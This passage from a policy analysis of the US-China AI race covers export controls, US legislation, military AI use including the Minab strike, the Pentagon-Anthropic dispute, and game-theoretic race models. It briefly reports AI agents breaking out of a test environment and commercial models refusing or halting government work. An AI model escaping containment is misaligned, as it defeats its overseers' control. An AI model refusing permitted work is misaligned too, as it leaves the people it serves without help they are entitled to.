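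Chip controls become less effective as the target country learns to do without the chips. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chips, though he thought those were probably many years behind. The controls also give Chinese developers a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise reject, and their orders pay for the next generation.

**Chipmaking equipment.** Controls on equipment are meant to delay that substitution. In 2023 the United States added more types of machine to its control list and extended licensing requirements beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. These controls act slowly because the machines China already owns keep working. They probably also stay effective longest, since few companies can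 build the most advanced machines. But the United States cannot apply them fully without the Netherlands and Japan, and some senators want to compel both countries to match American restrictions. A middle power that makes an irreplaceable product can therefore have great influence on the race but little freedom to decide how to use it.

**Rare earths.** China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls that also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. It suspended these for a year after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January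 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the April licensing rules never stopped. A separate suspension, for minerals including gallium and germanium, runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

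These controls work by threatening carmakers and arms manufacturers, whose losses Washington cannot ignore, but they do little to slow American AI directly. Each threat also gives other countries more reason to pay for their own mines and refineries, although those take years to build.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, they would cover models that companies install abroad, but not models that foreigners use through a website, an app or a programming interface. Exporters had to register some transfers while the rules were still in draft. According to Rong, a model would be restricted if it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or ranks among the world's ten best.

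The proposal exempts technology that is already public. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions would be exempt, while Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would be covered. The controls would therefore mainly help stop foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies and their unpublished methods. Beijing had already blocked one such purchase. The AI-agent company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

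China's commerce ministry said that one purpose of its proposed export controls was to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software on its own. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. Each model that Chinese companies release openly leaves Beijing with less to withhold. Beijing could keep the country's best models closed, and by July officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access. But Chinese companies win users abroad by offering free models, so tighter controls would hurt China's chances of spreading its technology and setting the rules.

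The EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and restrict a model's sale. Unlike any chip control, this control over market access reaches both American and Chinese companies. But developers can launch late in Europe or stay away, as Meta did with some Llama models in 2024. The threat of exclusion is also weaker if European businesses need the excluded products to compete, and it does nothing about models that a company uses only inside its own laboratories outside the EU.

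A government can also choose which developers to buy from or invest in. China's government has more than 2,000 investment funds that direct money to sectors such as chips and robots. The US government can reward safer suppliers with contracts, but it has also used its purchasing power against caution, as when Anthropic lost government work over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Government contracts influence a developer less as its private revenue grows.

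### When a lever is no use as an offer

A state can withhold something to keep a rival weak or offer it in return for a concession, but it is hard to do both. If the United States intends to keep China behind no matter what China does, no concession will get China the chips, so China has no reason to make one. The conditions in the January chip rule, for example, protect American supply and screen users, but they do not offer China more chips in return for more careful AI development.

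Suppose that a steady supply of advanced chips is worth 30 to China, and that it would lose 20 by accepting limits on its most powerful models. The United States would gain 25 from those limits and lose 15 by selling the chips, because its lead would shrink. A trade would leave each side 10 better off. But if China thinks there is an even chance that the United States will cut off the supply once it has accepted the limits, the chips are worth only 15 to it on average, and it refuses. It would also refuse if Chinese chips improved until the American ones were worth only 15 to it. American controls encourage both the distrust and the improvement, so using chips to hold China back makes them less useful for bargaining later.

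China's suspended mineral controls are easier to bargain with than American chips. Beijing can renew the suspension for two months at a time and end it if talks fail. Washington cannot recover chips after delivery if China breaks its word, and the chips keep working for years. It could reduce that risk by allowing sales in small batches, each conditional on China's conduct so far, but only if it first told Beijing what conduct would earn the next batch.

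Governments also make concessions without getting anything definite in return. Trump suggested in November that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Such a delay may preserve a trade truce, but it does not commit China to anything on AI. Bessent says the American aim is to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As the two countries become less dependent on each other, each will have fewer threats and concessions to bargain with.

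### Politics at home

A foreign government has to judge whether American leaders mean a promise to hold back and whether they could keep it. In September 2026 Congress had no consensus on AI rules and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). When Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up an alert system for AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

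His administration has gone further than his words suggest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes the administration as already operating something close to an approval system for new models. But a practice that depends on one president's preferences can end when he changes his mind or leaves office, so it is a poor basis for a lasting agreement.

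A law would be more durable. By early December, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions.

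The SAFE AI Act matters most for diplomacy, because it would let officials require limits on how fast a developer's capabilities grow. A president with that power could promise China a matching slowdown and have the legal means to deliver it. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months before a presidential election.

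State governments have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for the most advanced models, and none of the three federal proposals would override stronger state rules. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to negotiate a shared limit on their pace that outsiders could verify. State laws would survive a change of president. But they bind companies that operate in those states without securing anything from China, so opponents can present them as unilateral restraint.

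China's leaders face no comparable fight in an independent legislature, so they can probably make commitments faster. They still have to settle competing aims. In July, Trivium China described officials as weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks when deciding how freely to let the models go abroad. Americans can follow the dispute over the SAFE AI Act in public hearings and draft texts, but they see much less of the debate in Beijing and would have less warning if the side that favoured restraint began to lose.

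## What do militaries want, and what levers do they hold?

Armed forces answer to governments but do not always want the same things. In March 2026 the Pentagon, the US defence department, ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems as a security risk. In April White House officials were discussing with the company how to use its new Mythos model. According to press reports cited in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, was already using Mythos.

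A military has its own budget to defend and contractors who depend on it. It works largely in secret, so legislators and foreign governments often learn late what it is building. Its commanders answer directly for failure in battle, so they plan for the worst a rival might do, even if they think it unlikely.

Suppose a military's planners see a 20% chance that a rival is secretly building an AI-guided strike force. They put the loss from facing that force unprepared at 100 and the burden of building a matching one at 10. Not building has an expected loss of 20, so they build, even though the rival is probably not building such a force. The rival now sees a real force, and its planners make the same calculation with a higher probability. Neither side's planners have counted the other side's reaction as a loss.

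### Reasons for speed and reasons for care

AI could help militaries strike faster, which matters because targets move. A force that can turn a satellite picture into a strike within minutes can hit a missile launcher that would be gone in an hour. AI could also help militaries field weapons in greater numbers. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years to counter China's larger stock of ships, missiles and troops. China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat forces. Planners on each side can see the other's programme as a warning that they may be caught by surprise.

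Officers also have reasons to be cautious about automated weapons. An unreliable weapon endangers its own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. Commanders also want to decide for themselves when fighting starts or spreads. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An automatic response would have left no time for that judgement. The Chinese army serves the Communist Party before the state, which probably gives its leaders a further reason to distrust weapons that choose their own targets. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, so an officer who fires without checking may face prosecution.

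American policy reflects both sets of motives. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each strike. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favored speed and promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He told officials to include a term in every contract for AI services allowing the Pentagon to use the AI for any lawful purpose.

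An army's reasons for caution are mostly about how it uses AI. They give it little reason to want slower AI progress, because a commander who finds a system unreliable may ask for a better model sooner.

### Maven and the strike on Minab

The Pentagon's Maven system, built by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence data and helps officers choose targets. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to analyse intelligence, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to comply. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day, and the US armed forces still relied heavily on Maven and Claude, according to Tangermann's *After Banning Anthropic From Military Use, Pentagon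 Still Relying Heavily on It*. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab.

The death toll is known only roughly, but a United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the victims were children. Trump blamed Iran, but both the UN mission and officials involved in the Pentagon's review attributed the strike to American forces. The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress asked for the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school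 strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a headline that goes further than the officials did. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. Amodei of Anthropic also said that a human decides, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The UN mission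 saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Even if Petraeus is right, a person's approval is a safeguard only if that person has the time and information to say no. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though planners had presumably prepared many of them in advance. If 1% of the target files were wrong, ten strikes would hit the wrong place. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours, or about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts, which is a small expense for a force that fires cruise missiles. The analysts would also need recent pictures, and buying a better model would not have replaced the checking or the pictures.

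An army has a strong interest in reliable systems because an error that kills its own soldiers or loses a battle hurts it immediately. It has less reason to prevent errors that kill foreign civilians when the findings stay secret, because those errors hurt it much less, just as a developer suffers little from a disaster that falls on outsiders.

### What armed forces can give and withhold

Money is a weak lever, at least over the largest developers. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, signed in July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter. That is about 0.15% of the $17 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon has far more power through its other suppliers. Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Read literally, that included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which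 sell Anthropic its computing power.

Security clearances determine which companies can compete for secret work. Anthropic waited 18 months for its top-secret clearance. Claude was then the only AI model on classified systems for some time, and the Pentagon found that it depended on Anthropic too. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's technology policy, told colleagues what would happen if Anthropic withdrew, and he recalled "a whoa moment for the whole leadership", Fortune (2026) reported. Secrecy also limits what a supplier knows. Anthropic cannot see what military users ask Claude and has no technical means of enforcing its terms, so its restrictions are only contractual.

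Armed forces also influence their own governments through intelligence. Civilian leaders often depend on secret assessments to judge how far ahead a rival is, and those assessments can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and the Air Force's estimates were among the highest. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, the intelligence agencies put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. A similar error about a secret Chinese AI project could persuade a president to race against a project that does not exist. Armed forces can also put pressure on foreign rivals by threatening to sabotage their data centres.

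### The Pentagon against Anthropic

From the start, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. They allowed many other uses, including offensive hacking and analyzing foreign intelligence. The Pentagon granted the company its clearance while these terms were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform for military staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official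 answered that both categories had large grey areas, and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately or have Claude unexpectedly block something. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officers phone the company in real time to ask for an exception.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. The District Court later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused. Trump announced the government-wide ban more than an hour before the deadline, and Hegseth followed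 with his order to contractors. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a memorandum in which Michael called Anthropic hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Because Hegseth had invoked two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government and had denied it a chance to respond first. Michael's memorandum had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government backed away from the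 claim. Lin struck down the designation under one law and blocked both Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that can review designations under the second law. In April it declined to suspend the designation during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. Anthropic therefore remains shut out of the military work this designation covers, despite its victory in San Francisco. On 13 October it asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted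 that it would probably agree to do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

A developer can train a model to refuse, so the majority's fear does not depend on a hidden switch. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control, a US health agency. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone relies on it, and this testing protects better against sudden refusals than a contract that permits every lawful use.

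### Can a developer set limits on an army?

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by mid-September. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A single developer that refuses to supply an army cannot stop it from buying the same thing elsewhere. If every developer of comparable models had insisted on the same limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, compel one of the companies or do without such models. Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court, but only in a personal capacity.

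The change also caused problems for the Pentagon. Michael called it a mistake to have depended on one model, whoever made it. He said that soldiers using Maven preferred ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, but he had an obvious interest in saying so. Air Force Times (2026) reported that some users put off switching and that one contractor complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers. Scientific American quoted Kahn, who studies how people come to trust machines too much. She worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's familiar mistakes while its replacement made new ones, which is a serious concern after Minab.

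The punishment was milder in practice than Hegseth had announced. Government lawyers told the court in San Francisco that contractors could still use Claude for non-military work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions in lost business, yet it went on to hold the largest public offering on record. A smaller company might not have survived. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former national security officials warned that the appeals ruling, if it stood, would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. Such a threat makes it more expensive for developers to refuse military demands.

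Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, so it is reasonable to want elected officials to decide how an army fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system. This is a sound reason to buy from another supplier, but a weaker reason to damage the first supplier's other business.

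Anthropic's limits were also narrow. Neither stopped Maven from recommending targets to officers who approved them, so the limits would not have prevented the strike on Minab.

### The same models and chips

Armed forces once developed many of their most important technologies themselves, but with AI they mostly adapt what companies sell to everyone. Claude Gov is a variant of the commercial model with fewer restrictions for national security users, and the models that replaced it in classified systems are versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Mythos finds flaws in software, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. The same data centre can train a medical model one month and a targeting model the next.

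Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally use about 90%, so inspectors can measure the enrichment level. Civilian and military AI models have no comparable physical difference, so an inspector would have to look at what the chips are computing, which could expose military secrets.

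Governments often exempt their armed forces from rules on AI. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used solely for military purposes. Such an exemption does little harm in a consumer safety law, but it could ruin an agreement to limit the most powerful models. Suppose two states agree that no company will train a model above a certain size. If the agreement exempts military projects, either state can continue the same training, with the same staff and machines, by signing a defence contract, and each will expect the other to do so.

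Without an exemption, a limit on capabilities would apply to the army's own tools. Michael wanted several suppliers partly because the Pentagon might otherwise be left with a model that had not "kept up with the frontier". If all developers slowed down together, he would not have to worry about having picked the wrong one, but he would still worry about China. Armed forces would probably accept shared safety testing more easily than a limit on capabilities, because they already test the models they buy and benefit from learning how those models fail.

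## When is holding back in a rival's own interest?

Developers, governments and militaries all have to weigh what they could win in a race against the danger of racing. Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games are defined by how each actor ranks the outcomes, and rankings don't show how great the danger must be before an actor chooses to hold back. Working that out requires numerical payoffs.

### A race in numbers

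Suppose two rivals each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, they share the benefits of AI and get 50 each. If either races, the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0. Racing can end in a disaster, in which case neither gets the prize and each loses D. The chance of disaster is 15% if one side races and 20% if both do. A lone racer wins unless there is a disaster, and two racers have an equal chance of winning.

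If D is 0, a disaster is no worse than losing. Racing alone then yields 85 on average (85% of 100), and mutual racing yields 40 each (80% of 50). Each side does better by racing whether its rival holds back (85 against 50) or races (40 against 0), so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

If D is 400, racing alone yields 25, because a 15% chance of losing 400 subtracts an expected 60 from the 85. If both race, each gets minus 40, and a side that holds back while its rival races gets minus 60. Each side now does best by matching its rival, which makes this an assurance game.

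| Expected payoff to A | D = 0 | D = 400 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only A races | 85 | 25 | −65 |
| Both race | 40 | −40 | −160 |
| Only B races | 0 | −60 | −150 |

The general rule follows from the same sum. Let p be the chance of disaster when one side races. A lone racer gets 100 with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p, so it expects 100 − p(100 + D). Holding back alongside the rival yields 50. Against a rival that holds back, restraint therefore pays when

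p > 50 / (100 + D)

This threshold is 50% if D is 0, 10% if D is 400 and about 0.5% if D is 10,000. At the assumed risk of 15%, holding back is the best response to a rival that holds back if D is above about 233.

If the other side races, D must be much larger for holding back to be the best reply. Holding back gives up an expected 40 and lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 15%, so it is the better choice only if D exceeds 800.

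When D is between 233 and 800, a side's best choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. It needs less trust as the danger grows. With D at 300, a side does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to do the same, and with D at 400 that threshold falls to 44%.

Fear of defeat raises the level of trust that restraint requires. Suppose losing to the rival is worth minus 100 instead of 0. Restraint is still the best reply to restraint, but with D at 400 the trust required rises from 44% to 72%. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

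A larger prize also makes racing more attractive. If winning is worth 200 and each side gets 100 when both hold back, a lone racer expects 110 even with D at 400. Racing alone then beats holding back together, so the rivals are again in a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments that agree about the danger may still choose differently because one expects more from winning.

### How much safety rivals give up

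Real developers can cut some precautions and keep others. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

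A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, either can raise its chance of winning by cutting its safety slightly. This gain matters more when enmity is high and μ is low. But the cut also adds risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. For n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of μ divided by (enmity × n), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ at 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%.

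The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know.

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In a model of an AI race, teams keep more of their precautions when skill mostly decides the winner, because cutting corners then gains them little. The race is also safer when teams mind less if a rival wins. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams cut corners then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

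Teams choose more safety when they know neither their own skill nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. If teams already know their own skill, telling them about each other's increases the danger when enmity is high but can reduce it when enmity is low.

These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured μ or enmity for real developers. The payoffs also make racing look attractive, because even at full enmity a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory (D = 0 in the numerical example). A team that feared extinction more than defeat would choose more safety.

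A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), supports the concern about the number of competitors. It finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, each firm may as well take part and hope to win. This helps explain why a developer might sincerely ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since common rules would relieve it of the pressure to match its rivals.

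### Leaders and laggards

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines how a state's position in the race affects the risks it takes. In the model, two states learn about a dangerous technology at an unpredictable pace. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it safely.

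A lagging state waits if it is too far behind to win even by deploying a technology it barely understands. If it is capable enough to have a real chance and enmity is high, it takes that risk. The leader may then deploy early as well, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In these conditions, the danger falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a technology it understands better. With less enmity, catching up can increase the danger by giving a state that would have waited a reason to deploy.

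These results make the case for chip controls less clear. If controls kept China far behind, they might discourage it from gambling. If they kept it only slightly behind and worsened relations, China could become the kind of capable, frustrated laggard that is dangerous in the model. Stafford and colleagues caution against trying to fine-tune the gap between great powers and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, lower enmity never increases the risk.

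Safety research, by contrast, can make a disaster more likely. In one numerical case, the states can settle on never using the riskiest version available if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Below about 17%, they always use it. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of a disaster, because states would start using a version they had avoided. A much larger improvement would still make everyone safer.

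### What rivals know about each other

Luck, as well as skill and caution, affects who makes a discovery. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. They call a race decisive if a small advantage greatly improves a state's chance of winning. Suppose two states have equal skill and one cuts its safety level by 0.1. If decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to just over 52%, which is hardly worth the danger, but if decisiveness is 10, it rises to 73%.

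Decisive races are therefore usually more dangerous, and decisiveness also determines whether openness about capabilities makes a race safer. If two states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has less reason to gamble, but if they learn that they are close, both have more reason to rush. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

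Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the United States would give up. But the American overestimate of Soviet missiles spurred the United States to build more of its own, and by 1965 it had built more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved a real but narrow Soviet lead, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

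The development of the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government was much more confident that money and effort would produce a weapon, and it spent heavily to build one quickly.

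These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they are weak evidence for it. The missile build-up was also largely a contest to make more of an existing weapon, while the model concerns a race to invent a new one. The war with Germany is enough to explain most of the haste to build the atomic bomb.

If developers can reliably turn more compute into better models, the AI race may be fairly decisive, and news that a rival is only months behind could encourage them to cut corners. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can respond to each other as the race goes on, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. Information is more useful to rivals that can act on it by slowing down together than to rivals that choose only once.

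### Two opposite conclusions

Two recent papers apply this kind of reasoning to states and seem to contradict each other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) suggest that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until states can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that it could be in a state's own interest to have a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans in almost all economically relevant work.

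In the RAND model, the first country to develop AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both accelerate or both hold back, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c, whichever country comes first.

If its rival is careful, a country that accelerates raises its own chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Where being first is worth A and being second is worth B, the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in an assurance game if c is larger. For example, if A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.1, the gain is 40, so holding back against a careful rival is in a country's own interest only if c is more than 40.

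If its rival accelerates, a country bears c whether or not it accelerates too. Accelerating still gains it 40 and adds nothing to the danger, so accelerating is its best response however large c is.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depends on the winner's own precautions. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, while a state that pauses has no chance of causing one. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can, so the "pause" resembles slow and perfectly safe development more than a complete halt.

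For equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race where luck matters little (0.1 on the paper's scale), the formulas imply that a state should pause if its rival pauses and a disaster would be more than 1.6 times as bad for it as a safe win would be good. If a disaster would be more than 8.9 times as bad, the state should pause even if its rival races.

| Model | Restraint is the best reply to restraint if | Restraint is the best reply to racing if |
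|---|---|---|
| Numerical example above | a disaster costs more than 2.3 times the prize | a disaster costs more than 8 times the prize |
| Abraham and colleagues | c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B) | never |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rivals | a disaster costs more than 1.6 times the prize | a disaster costs more than 8.9 times the prize |

The papers therefore agree that a state does better by being careful if its rival is careful and the danger is large enough. They disagree about how to respond to a rival that races, because they make different assumptions about whether stopping alone makes a disaster less likely. In the RAND model it does not, but in the moratorium model it lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%, because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning safely against an equal rival.

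Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, extends the RAND assumption. Tan considers rivals already in a race, each expecting the other to continue, and concludes that even an existential danger would not deter them. In the numerical example, if the chance of disaster is 20% whether one side races or both do, racing against a racer yields 40 − 0.2D and holding back yields −0.2D. The expected cost of disaster is the same either way, so racing is better by 40 for every value of D.

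Even a small reduction in risk can undo this cancellation, at least in a one-time choice. If one side can lower the chance of disaster from 20% to 19% by stopping alone, restraint becomes its best reply to a racing rival once the loss D exceeds 4,000, or 40 times the prize. A government that took human extinction seriously might well put the loss higher than that.

Neither extreme probably describes AI correctly. The moratorium model ends when one state succeeds, though its authors acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in 2026, before anyone had won the race, so several developers can create danger at once. A state that stops alone removes only one source of danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states also invest less in safety when the loser's work can cause a disaster too, because each then controls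 a smaller part of the total risk.

A second difference concerns what governments believe today. The RAND report does not estimate A, B, c or x, so its equations do not show whether incentives will continue to favour acceleration. That also depends on whether the countries trust each other. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, official statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban. Their evidence shows concern, but not how officials weigh that concern against the prize.

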